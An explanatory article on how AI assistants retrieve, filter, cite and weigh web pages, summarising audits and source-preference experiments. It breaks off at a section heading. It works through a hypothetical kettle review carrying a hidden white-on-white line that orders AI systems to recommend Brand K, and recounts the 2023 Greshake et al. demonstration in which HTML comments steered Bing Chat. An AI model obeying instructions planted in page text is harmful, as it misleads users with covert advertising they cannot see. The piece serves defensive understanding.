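# How AI assistants screen, rank and trust web pages, including pages that carry instructions for AI

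## What happens to a web page between a question and an AI assistant's answer?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot answer questions using a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. On its own, a model can draw only on its training, which ends at some date, so most of the large assistants can also search the web for newer information, such as current prices or the results of a recent election. Some assistants, called agents, can also take actions such as clicking, buying, sending messages or running code.

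An ordinary search engine returns a list of links, and the user judges the pages. With an AI assistant, software does much of that judging first. It chooses pages, takes text from them and writes an answer, and the user may never open those pages.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an assistant which electric kettle to buy for under $60. The search results include a kettle review on a small blog. Most of the review covers boiling times, noise and the quality of the lid. But the blogger has also added an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI systems to recommend Brand K over all other brands.

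### From the question to the context

The assistant first decides whether to search at all. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for developers who connect the company's Claude models to the web, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when stable knowledge is enough. The assistant would probably answer a question about how kettles work without searching, but it searches the web for the shopping question because prices and product ranges change.

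The assistant rarely searches for the user's exact words. In a guide for website owners, Google uses the term "query fan-out" for a set of related searches that the model generates and runs at the same time. In Google's example, a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds might prompt separate searches for the best herbicides, chemical-free ways to remove weeds and ways to prevent them. The kettle question might become searches for the best cheap kettles, the quietest kettles and common kettle faults. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT also rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, and may send narrower ones after looking at the first results. If the user has switched on the memory feature, saved facts can shape the queries too, so a vegan in San Francisco who asks about nearby restaurants may trigger a search for vegan restaurants in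 that city. Two people who type the same kettle question may therefore start with different candidate pages, and the blog can be among them if it matches one of the model's searches, even if it doesn't match what the user typed.

The candidates come from an index, a stored catalogue of pages that a search company's software has already visited. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* says that a search for "cat" could return over 55 million results, which algorithms must then put in order. Google, like researchers, calls the whole process retrieval-augmented generation. It says its ordinary ranking systems retrieve relevant and up-to-date pages from the search index, and its AI systems then review those pages and write a response with links to the ones that support it. A page can appear in Google's AI answers only if Google has indexed it and could show it in ordinary results with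 a snippet, the short extract under a link. OpenAI asks site owners to allow its own crawler and promises no particular placement. It says its ranking depends on "multiple factors" but does not list them on that page, and outsiders know the order of the steps better than how the factors are weighted.

A high rank may only get a page a closer look. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, when a developer has enabled both searching and fetching, Claude usually searches, selects the most promising results, retrieves their full text and analyses it. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and a large research paper in PDF about 125,000. Developers can set a maximum length, and the tool cuts off any text beyond it. Under the 100,000-token limit in Anthropic's sample code, that research paper would lose a fifth of its text. The tool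 also keeps copies of earlier results, so the text may be older than the live page. As of June 2026 it could not handle sites that build their pages with JavaScript, so a kettle review on such a site might never reach Claude.

An AI model can receive the same web page in different forms. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) compared four common ones: plain text with the formatting code removed; the HTML, which is the code a browser uses to build the page; the server's raw response, which adds technical headers; and a snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. Agents that operate a browser may work from screenshots or from the accessibility tree, a structured description of the page that browsers supply to screen readers for blind users.

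Some or all of this text then enters the context, which is the text the model can use when it writes its answer. Anthropic's basic search tool adds every result to the context. Newer versions let Claude write a short program to filter the results first. Anthropic says this improves relevance and reduces cost, but it is not a security measure. A filter that kept only prices and boiling times could happen to remove the blogger's hidden line, while one that looked for the word "recommend" could keep it.

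Last, the model writes its answer and attaches citations. In Anthropic's format, each citation includes the page's address and title and the passage that supports the claim. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the source and check. This is sound advice, but it would not help much with the kettle, because the sentence that mattered is white text on a white background. A user who opened the blog would see a normal-looking review.

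### Why page text can work as an instruction

The blogger's trick depends on the fact that a language model takes in all its text as a single input. An application that summarises a web page joins the page's text to the user's request and gives the model the combination (Microsoft, 2025). In the kettle case, the model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and the text of several reviews as one run of tokens.

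In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that engineers are misled by prompt injection's resemblance to a well-known attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data through separate channels, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no second channel. David C writes that there is "only ever 'next token'", which the model predicts from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can label the parts of the input and train models to give some parts priority, and both measures help. But Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining prompt injection* that this training teaches the model to prefer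 some instructions over others and does not give it separate channels.

A browser applies the page's styling, so it displays the hidden instruction as white letters on a white background. A program that reduces the page to plain text discards the styling and keeps the words, so the instruction looks like any other sentence in the review. Text can also be in places that a browser never displays, such as HTML comments or the headers of the server's response, and it reaches the model when the software passes those parts along. About 70% of the injected instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web were in places of this kind. The form of the page also affects how often models comply, since plain text removes the signs that somebody hid the instruction.

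Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for text in outside content, such as a web page, that is written to make a model follow the writer's instructions instead of the user's. It is "indirect" because the attacker doesn't type to the model himself. By Rijo's account, the security company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison proposed the broader and slightly older term "prompt injection" that September, after Riley Goodside demonstrated it publicly.

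*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of the indirect form in February 2023. The researchers built mock assistants that could search, view pages and handle e-mail, all with prepared content. They also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on the GPT-4 model. A sidebar in Microsoft's browser let the chatbot read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in the HTML comments of pages on their own machines, to avoid planting anything on the public web, and then chatted as an ordinary user would. The instructions steered the chatbot, usually for the rest of the conversation. Some requests that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them got through when a page supplied them. Greshake and colleagues foresaw that such attacks could be used for undisclosed advertising, among other things, which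 is what the kettle blogger is attempting.

The paper included sample conversations but no success rates, so it showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. Models have also changed a great deal since then. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that newer models obey blunt commands less often, and that attackers have turned to plausible stories and false claims of authority. Models still read their input as a single run of tokens.

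### Believing a page and obeying it

Discussions of AI search often confuse two kinds of trust, believing a page and obeying it. An assistant believes a page when it treats the page's claims as evidence, as when it repeats the blog's figure of three minutes for the Brand K kettle's boiling time. It obeys a page when it carries out the page's instructions, as it would if it recommended Brand K because of the hidden line. A good assistant believes some pages more than others, but it should obey a page only if the user has asked it to, for example by telling it to install a program using the steps on that page.

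Either kind of trust can fail without the other. Suppose the blogger replaces the hidden line with a visible claim that laboratory tests ranked Brand K first, although no such tests took place. The page no longer contains an instruction, but even an assistant with perfect resistance to injection would recommend the wrong kettle if it believed the claim. Or suppose a reputable shop lists accurate specifications, but a customer review on the page includes an order to AI systems. The assistant has good reason to believe the shop about the wattage but no reason to obey the reviewer. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions in readers' comments and in listings that outsiders had posted on larger platforms, so a site's reputation is a poor guide to whether every sentence on it is safe.

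Some texts combine a claim about the page with a command to the model. One template in the same study, found on hundreds of pages of a single website, describes the page as the authoritative source on its topic and tells the model to distrust every other source. A model could reject the command and still rate the page too highly because of the claim.

### Four points at which a page can drop out

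The first chance to stop the blog comes in the search index, before anyone has asked about kettles. Google's spam policies forbid text that site owners hide from people to manipulate search engines, such as white text on a white background. They also forbid cloaking, which means misleading users and search engines by showing them different content, and attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search. Sites that break these rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. The policies do allow some hidden text, such as collapsible sections and text meant for screen readers. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the explicit extension to AI responses to 15 May 2026 and notes that it added no new rules. Microsoft's Bing went a little further by including a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation in its rewritten guidelines,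 Search Engine Journal reported. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* quotes the penalties, which include lower visibility, reduced eligibility to support AI answers, and removal from the index.

Such a removal protects every user of the index at once. But a published policy is evidence only of what a company may do to a page, not of how many such pages it catches. The assistant can also bypass the index and fetch the page directly if the user pastes the blog's address into the conversation.

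A second check can take place after the software fetches the page and before the page enters the model's context. Developers who use Anthropic's tools can restrict searches to approved sites or block particular ones. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* mentions automated systems that scan for injection attempts and block them in real time. The blogger's line should be among the easiest for such a scanner to catch, but David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, even for lines like this, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Pages with no recognisable command are harder to catch. OpenAI concedes that these filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because a filter meant to stop the model from obeying planted instructions must then, in effect, detect a lie, often without the information it would need.

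If the blog gets through, the outcome depends on how the model handles it. Companies train models to put the user's instructions above anything in a web page that resembles an instruction, and developers can mark outside text as data. David C considers these methods worthwhile but partial, because the underlying technology doesn't itself distinguish instructions from data. They make the model less likely to obey a page's instructions but can't rule it out. In the kettle example, the model also reads the blog alongside other reviews, and if four of them rank Brand K near the bottom, it has reason to discount the blog's claims.

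The last check comes before the assistant acts, and is designed assuming the earlier ones sometimes fail. David C recommends fixed rules outside the model that limit what it can do, including the principle that a model processing a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. Claude's fetch tool, for instance, opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, which makes it harder for a hostile page to get private data sent out inside a new address. ChatGPT checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, and if so, either shows it to the user for approval or blocks it. OpenAI also has its agents ask for confirmation before steps such as a purchase.

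This check does little in the kettle example. If the assistant only answers questions, the biased recommendation is already the harm, and there is no action to intercept. If the assistant is an agent and offers to place the order, it asks the user to confirm one Brand K kettle at $49. The request looks normal because the user asked for a recommendation, and the confirmation screen doesn't show that the recommendation came from the blogger.

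## Which pages do assistants retrieve and cite?

Companies describe only in outline how their assistants answer questions, so most public knowledge of how assistants choose sources comes from audits. In an audit, researchers send many questions to several assistants, record the links they return, and compare those links across assistants or with ordinary search results.

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, is one of the broadest audits. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues ran 4,706 English queries through Google's ordinary search and through AI systems, mostly in September 2025. The queries included real Bing searches, questions people had put to ChatGPT, and queries about shopping, politics and trending news. The first version of the study covered four AI systems: AI Overviews,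 the summaries Google places above its search results; Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, with search switched on; and two forms of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that always searches and one that decides whether to search. The Decoder summarised that version in *AI chatbots use different sources than Google search*. The revised version adds Sonar, from the AI search company Perplexity.

### When assistants search

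The version of GPT-4o with optional search seldom searched, except on shopping and recent US executive orders. It averaged less than one link per answer, compared with 4 for the version that always searches, 9 each for AI Overviews and Gemini, and 14 for Sonar.

Not searching is sometimes the better choice. Kirsten and colleagues also asked every system for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. The version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search got them all right without searching. Gemini and Sonar also got them all right, but searched every time. AI Overviews made the only mistake, giving Atlanta as the capital of the country of Georgia. But not searching hurt GPT-4o's answers about news. When asked how the boxer Ricky Hatton had died, the same version answered from memory that he was alive.

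Newer models still differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected logs of 171,264 conversations that 613 volunteers had with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, including the searches, the results and the links in each answer. They also sent the same 1,000 prompts to a model from each company through its API, the interface that programmers use. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of the prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

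Part of this gap comes from the standing instructions that a company gives its model. When the researchers gave OpenAI's older o4-mini the instructions for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634. That is still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat, so the model itself seems to matter more. Frequent searching did not reliably improve the answers. An AI judge scored each model's accuracy out of 5, with and without search, on the prompts where that model had chosen to search. GPT-5.3-chat's score rose from 2.81 to 3.50 with search, but Claude's fell from 3.41 to 3.29. GPT-5.3-chat may have gained more because it searched only where its built-in knowledge was weakest.

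### Overlap with ordinary search results

When an assistant searches, many of its sources are pages a Google user would not see. Kirsten and colleagues found that, on average, 53% of the domains (website names, such as wikipedia.org) in an AI Overview were missing from Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27% were missing even from the top hundred. The overlap was smaller for exact pages, with more than 40% of the links outside the top hundred.

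*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in December 2025 on a benchmark of 11,500 queries. It measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of different pages in both. For example, two lists of ten pages with three in common contain 17 different pages, so they score 3/17, or about 0.18. AI Overviews scored an average of about 0.18 against Google's ordinary results, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.16. AI Overviews and Gemini scored only 0.11 against each other, although Google makes both.

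Chance explains some but not most of this. When the researchers ran the same queries twice at the same time, the similarity between the two sets of results was 0.66 for AI Overviews, 0.46 for Gemini and 0.78 for ordinary search.

Two conventional search engines can disagree more than Google's ordinary and AI search do, so it would be easy to read too much into the low overlap. Grossman and colleagues also compared Google's ordinary results with Bing's on 100 queries, using a second measure that gives more weight to the top of each list. Google and Bing scored 0.14, lower than Google against AI Overviews (0.23) or Gemini (0.21).

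The overlap is especially low for shopping. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) used 1,000 queries asking for rankings of products and services, such as laptops, airlines and credit cards, and compared the domains each assistant cited with Google's top ten. The average overlap was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro. For more than half of the queries, GPT-4o cited no domain from Google's top ten.

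*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) gives the lowest estimate of the difference. Its 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 returned 7,583 AI Overviews. About 30% of the cited domains were missing from the first page of results, compared with the 53% that Kirsten and colleagues found missing from the top ten. The two figures are closer than they look, because Xu and colleagues counted every link on the first page, about 32 per search by their totals, which gave a cited domain more chances to match. Half of their searches were also about sport.

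Xu and colleagues conclude that AI Overviews choose sources by a different mechanism from Google's ranking algorithm. Query fan-out, in which Google's model generates related searches, could also explain the low overlap between citations and search results. A page could rank first for one of those related searches but not rank at all for the user's original query. Because the audits compare citations only with results for the original query, they would find low overlap even if Google's ordinary ranking determined many of the citations.

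The sources also change over time and with small changes in wording. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, only 18% of the pages in AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for ordinary search. Grossman and colleagues edited queries by adding or removing question marks, swapping "what is" for "what's", and spelling out abbreviations. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, similarity in AI Overviews fell from 0.69 for an identical query to 0.49 for an edited one. In ordinary search, it fell from 0.86 to 0.74. A site owner therefore learns very little from checking only once whether an assistant cites the site.

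### What kinds of site they cite

The AI systems cite somewhat less popular sites than ordinary search does. Kirsten and colleagues looked up each domain in Tranco, a public ranking of websites by popularity. Of the domains in Google's ordinary results, 38% were in the top 1,000, compared with 34% for AI Overviews and 35% for the GPT-4o that decides for itself whether to search. Grossman and colleagues found a larger gap in the first position, which went to a top-1,000 site for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. The order matters because an AI Overview shows only three sources until the user clicks for more.

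Amani and colleagues found that the assistants in their study favoured popular sites. They compared the pages an assistant cited with all the pages its own search had returned, and the cited pages came from higher-ranked domains. Both this and the apparently opposite finding above can be true if AI search gathers a wide range of pages and the model then tends to cite the better-known ones.

Assistants differ in the types of site they prefer. Chen and colleagues sorted the sources for 300 questions about consumer electronics into brands' own sites, independent media and social platforms. Social platforms supplied 34% of Google's ordinary results, 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude's. Independent media supplied 65% of Claude's citations. When the question suggested that the user was ready to buy, every assistant cited mostly brands' own sites, which supplied between 52% and 68% of citations.

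In the logs that Amani and colleagues collected, the assistants received very different search results, even before they chose what to cite. Reddit and YouTube dominated ChatGPT's and Grok's results but were absent from Claude's. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform, was prominent in DeepSeek's results and absent from the other three.

Some systems often cite their owners' sites. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite google.com and YouTube more often than Google's ordinary results include them. According to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese company Baidu, took 20.0% of its citations from Baidu's publishing platform, Baijiahao, more than from any other source. ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, took 13.6% of its citations from Toutiao, which ByteDance also owns. Citation counts don't show whether these companies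 favour their own platforms deliberately or simply have easier access to them.

The assistants also cite newer pages than Google returns. For rankings of consumer electronics, Chen and colleagues found a median age of 62 days for Claude's sources, 80 for GPT-4o's, 90 for Perplexity's and 130 for Google's. For cars, the assistants' medians ranged from 148 to 217 days, compared with 493 for Google. However, the researchers could date only some of the pages, including fewer than half of Google's car results.

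### How few sites supply most citations

The largest count of citations by language covers questions about companies. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Żatuchin, 2026) combines three datasets with 167,551 citations, 128 brands and 13 languages. The largest dataset covers 66 brands, mainly from Nordic, Baltic and Central European countries, and has 131,514 citations to 21,033 domains. In that dataset, 18% of the domains (3,863) account for 80% of the citations.

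This distribution is concentrated, but 3,863 is still a large number of domains. Wikipedia, the most-cited domain, has only about 4% of the total. It ranks first in 11 of the 12 languages in this dataset. In Lithuanian, the most-cited domain is vz.lt, which combines a business newspaper with other services. In a separate Polish dataset, four recruitment sites together have 637 citations, more than twice as many as Polish Wikipedia. That comparison slightly favors the recruitment sites, because Żatuchin chose them after seeing the data and compared four sites with one.

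Ordinary search can be more concentrated than this. Xu and colleagues found that the five most frequent sites supplied 20% of the citations in AI Overviews but 47% of the links on the first page of Google's results. More than half of the sites that AI Overviews cited appeared only once in 40 days. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) reports a similar pattern in ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, where a fairly small group of sites recurs and a very large number hardly ever appear. The kettle blog would most likely be one of the rarely cited sites, but an assistant cites so many of these that one obscure page among its sources is not unusual.

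### Pages that assistants use without citing

An assistant usually receives many more pages than it cites. The logs from Amani and colleagues make it possible to compare the two numbers for real conversations:

| Assistant | Searches per prompt | Pages returned per prompt | Share of returned pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 43 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 1.8 | 17 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 4.6 | 41 | 1.8% |
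| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 14 | 34.1% |

The product's design affects the last column. Grok cited 1.8% of its results in these conversations, but 25.5% when the researchers used a Grok model through the API.

A page that an answer doesn't cite may still have contributed to it. To estimate how often this happens, Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and had a model check each claim against the text of the pages. Human checkers agreed with the model's verdicts 93% of the time. Between 30% and 46% of claims were supported by the citation placed right after them, and others were supported by a citation elsewhere in the answer. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims, depending on the system and setting, were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. At least 15% to 20% weren't supported by any of the pages.

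The estimate is rough because a page can support a claim without being its source. The model may have learned the same fact in training. There is also an error in the other direction, because the researchers checked the cited pages first and counted a claim as properly credited if one of them supported it, even if the model took the claim from an uncited page.

Even so, this is a serious problem for anyone who checks answers by following the links. If the kettle blog was among the 43 pages and the assistant didn't cite it, the blog's hidden line could still have tipped the recommendation towards Brand K, and the user would have no link to open.

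### What the companies disclose

Xu and colleagues report that, according to Google, AI Overviews use a custom Gemini model alongside the ordinary ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. Google describes the sources as "top web results". It says it shows an overview when this would add something to ordinary search and it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses", and that it shows overviews less often on sensitive topics. It does not publish the thresholds or the list of sensitive topics.

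Audits have not worked out the rule that determines when an overview appears. Xu and colleagues found overviews for 7.5% of trending queries about politics and 26.6% of those about health. Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of the US Congress is known for and received an overview 93.8% of the time. Phrasing probably explains much of the difference, since Xu and colleagues found overviews for 65% of searches worded as questions and under 10% of the rest.

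A website can block a crawler setting called Google-Extended in its robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors what they may fetch. Google says that this keeps the site's content out of training for future Gemini models and out of Gemini's sourced answers, but does not affect ordinary rankings or AI Overviews. Grossman and colleagues found support for the claim about sourced answers. Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, although ordinary search and AI Overviews each returned them for at least 20 queries. All 21 blocked Google-Extended. The claim about AI Overviews is less certain. Sites that block the setting also appeared less often in AI Overviews than in ordinary results, even after the researchers allowed for popularity and subject, and Google's stated policy does not explain why.

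The other companies disclose less. OpenAI's help page doesn't list the company's ranking factors, and researchers studying its instructions on when to search had to use copies that outsiders had reverse-engineered. Anthropic's documentation doesn't specify what makes a result promising enough for Claude to fetch. When Reddit is missing from Claude's search results, the cause could be the search index, a filter, a licensing dispute or Reddit's block on crawlers. Neither a user nor an auditor with the full conversation log can tell which.

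### What citations can't show

If the kettle blog is missing from a list of citations, it may have dropped out at any of the earlier steps, or the model may have used it and cited something else. These possibilities have very different implications for how well the assistant protects its users, but most audits can't distinguish between them. The donated logs help by showing which pages the search returned. They don't show which pages the search engine discarded earlier, or why the model passed over some of the returned pages. Żatuchin notes that learning what effect a page had on an answer would require records from inside the system or controlled changes to the sources. Citations also don't show whether somebody paid for the article.

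Citations are hard to count consistently. In Żatuchin's main dataset, Perplexity supplies 69% of all citations, but *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which tracked 651 queries from June to September 2026, found that Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers. The second count includes only links within the answer, which may explain the conflict. *Ask Again* (2026) points out that Perplexity can list sources without marking any of them as cited. The same two datasets also disagree about OpenAI. Brands' own websites receive 64% of ChatGPT's citations in one and about 16% of the OpenAI system's in the other. Neither percentage means much without knowing which questions were asked and how websites were assigned to brands, and the datasets differ on both.

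Many audits also query models through an API rather than the consumer apps that people use. Chen and colleagues did this, as did Kirsten and colleagues for most of their systems. *Sources of Truth* (2026) sent the same 1,140 prompts about mental health to both apps and APIs. The apps returned 14.0 citations per answer and the APIs 9.4. The gap was widest for OpenAI. ChatGPT cited 641 domains in English alone, while gpt-5.4-mini, the model behind the API, cited 31 in the whole study and answered without searching half of the time. An API audit is still useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but it is weak evidence of what a ChatGPT user sees.

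This is one reason to discount figures from companies that sell visibility in AI answers, when they collect their data through an API. The main reason is that these companies profit if website owners believe that citations are valuable and can be measured and influenced. Their figures may also reflect the questions that matter to their customers, and outsiders often can't see the questions or the rules for sorting the websites.

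Żatuchin's audit has a commercial connection of this kind, because Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which develops brand-intelligence tools and supplied the data. The audit deserves more weight than a typical marketing report because Żatuchin declared the connection, published the data and corrected the results. An earlier version stated that 85.7% of citations went to websites the brands did not own. Żatuchin withdrew that figure in November 2026 because the list of brand names used to calculate it was missing from the public files and the result could not be reproduced.

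## What makes an assistant believe one source over another?

The pages in a model's context often contradict each other. For example, one review may rank the Brand K kettle first and another may rank it last, but the assistant still has to answer the user.

To test which cues matter, researchers give a model passages that support opposite answers and record which answer it adopts. They then change only one cue, such as the date or the publisher's name, and ask again. If the answer changes, the cue caused it. Careful researchers also present the passages in both orders, because order alone can change the answer. Researchers call the resulting patterns in the output "preferences", without implying that the model has opinions.

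### Relevance to the question

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, ran an early version of this experiment on five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat. They used GPT-4 to write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and took passages on each side from Google results. The set for Llama 2 Chat had 238 questions and 2,208 passages. They paired each passage with opposing ones and calculated its win rate, the share of pairings in which the model gave the answer the passage supported.

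Relevance to the question mattered most. Edits that tied a passage more closely to the question raised its win rate substantially, even when they left the content almost unchanged. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either had no effect or lowered the win rate, although people in earlier credibility studies valued such features.

The researchers tested 2023 models and told them to use only the passages. They also left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models had little chance to judge a source by its reputation. Later experiments included this information.

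### Prior knowledge and repetition

A model also has facts from its training. In the earlier research that Wan and colleagues reviewed, models mostly accepted what a retrieved passage stated, even if it contradicted their training. But when two passages contradict each other, models tend to favor the one that matches their training. If a manufacturer recalled the Brand K kettle after the model's training ended, the model would be less likely to believe the one page that reports the recall.

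To remove this influence, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used facts about people, buildings and events that don't exist. They gave 13 models that anyone can download 7,440 pairs of contradictory facts, such as two birth dates for the same person. Each fact appeared in a table under the name of an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual. They measured how far the names shifted each model's probabilities. For example, if a model gave one birth date a 50% chance without sources and 60% with a government agency as its source, the shift was 10 percentage points.

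All 13 models favoured a fact with a named source over one without. Eleven ranked both government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and users with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title had little influence.

Repetition could overturn this ranking. When two social media users each supplied the same fact in a separate table, every model favored their version over the government agency's, with an average shift of 34 points. The shift was only 6 points when a single table carried both users' names, but 30 points when one user's table appeared twice. The models therefore responded mainly to how often the text appeared and very little to how many users supplied it.

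A careful reader should count sources in nearly the opposite way. Two independent reports are better evidence than one, but a copy adds no evidence, and the web is full of copies. Ten shops may all use the manufacturer's description of a kettle, for example. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Further training worked better and, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect by almost 80% in one small model, Gemma 3 4B.

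The experiment is artificial in important ways, because the models had to pick an answer immediately, without reasoning, from tables that contained no other evidence. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models still usually chose one of the conflicting answers.

### The publisher's name

Tests with invented sources show a preference for government agencies in general, but they can't show whether models prefer a particular source such as the BBC or Amazon. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with real names attached to news stories, research papers and products. The news stories came in pairs that had the same meaning but carried different outlets' names. The larger models had strong preferences and ranked the outlets similarly.

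Some of these preferences make sense. When choosing papers for a seminar, models picked those labelled as coming from the medical journal NEJM 96% of the time if the subject was health, but 19% if it was computer vision. Other preferences depend on how the source's name is written. GPT-4.1 nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when shown the full name and 53% when shown the handle @apfactcheck.

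Khan and colleagues then tested the models on real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same news. For each event, the models had to choose one of the three articles. Most favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Swapping the outlets' names shifted the choices noticeably, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often under a left-leaning or centrist name. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference. A model can choose an article without believing it, but an assistant that leaves out an article also leaves out the evidence in it.

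The strongest evidence on recent models comes from shopping, hotel and academic searches. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the live web and select items in response to 4,822 requests. The researchers compared items from different sites that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the results. All 12 models favoured Walmart, ten favoured Booking.com, and half avoided its competitor Expedia.

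Song and colleagues also compared items that differed by one requirement, counting only the cases in which a model chose one item and not the other. Models typically chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from an avoided site. The figure was 2% when the sites were swapped, and 19% when the models had no clear preference about either site.

Items from favoured sites could have had other merits, such as clearer descriptions, so the 68% doesn't prove that names were responsible. To test this, the researchers swapped the sites' names and kept the text the same. The models chose a product 19 to 65 percentage points more often, depending on the model, when it appeared under a favoured shop's name. The effect was 9 to 21 points for academic papers and 2 to 24 points for hotels, though three of the 12 hotel results were not statistically significant.

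Training can produce such a preference even when every judgement in the training data is fair. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products from shops with invented names. One shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the examples. When the models later chose between two equally good products, they picked that shop 70% to 75% of the time. Models trained with the name on the better product in half of the examples had no preference. This balanced training also almost eliminated the models' existing preference for Amazon over three competitors.

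A shop's reputation can be useful evidence when a listing is missing information. When a user set a price limit and the listing gave no price, some agents reasoned that a favoured shop is usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced the favoured shop's share of choices by 3 to 28 points in all five models tested. The preference didn't disappear, so missing information explains only part of it.

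### Publication dates

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested how publication dates affect the way seven older models, including GPT-4o, rank passages. Each model first ranked 100 passages by relevance to a query. The researchers then added a false publication date to each passage, from 1926 for the highest-ranked to 2025 for the lowest, and had the model rank them again. The average date in the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years more recent, depending on the model and the set of queries.

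This effect is small, since a model that ranked purely by date would have moved the average forward by 90 years. Some of it may also be noise, because the top ten started with the oldest dates and any reshuffling would have made it newer. The effect looks larger in a test on pairs of equally relevant passages. When the researchers dated the model's first choice to 1980 and the other passage to 2025, the model reversed up to 25% of its choices on average.

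Both tests measured which passages the models rated as relevant, not what they would have answered. A recent date is a much better reason to believe a page about the price of a kettle than one about how kettles work.

### The appearance of rigour

Wan and colleagues found that style hardly mattered, but in a newer experiment, models gave more weight to a source that described its method. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a figure, such as a company's customer retention rate. In one version, one source disagreed with the other three. When it only stated a number, the models mostly followed the majority. When it also described a plausible method, their estimates moved most of the way towards its number, and statistical results moved them further.

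Some of those results were impossible. In one, a sample of 2,400 customers supposedly produced a 95% confidence interval (the range likely to contain the true figure) only 0.06 percentage points wide. A real interval would be 3 to 4 points wide. Across the experiment, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

When the models reviewed the retention claim on its own, they identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the group chat, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned it in only 12% to 29% of cases, and in roughly half to three-quarters of those cases they endorsed the source anyway. No model caught a subtler error in a marketing example more than 23% of the time, even when reviewing it on its own.

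Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting the models to check the statistics makes them suspicious of everything, including valid results. In their figures for Claude Opus 4.5, however, such a prompt reduced the influence of impossible statistics by 0.24 and of valid ones by 0.05, on a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the dissenter. Technical jargon from the wrong field had almost no influence on most models, so they don't accept everything that sounds scientific.

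It isn't clear why this result differs from the earlier one. The models are newer, but the task is also different. Statistics are more obviously relevant to estimating a number in a chat than to answering yes or no from two web pages.

### Do models use what they know about sources?

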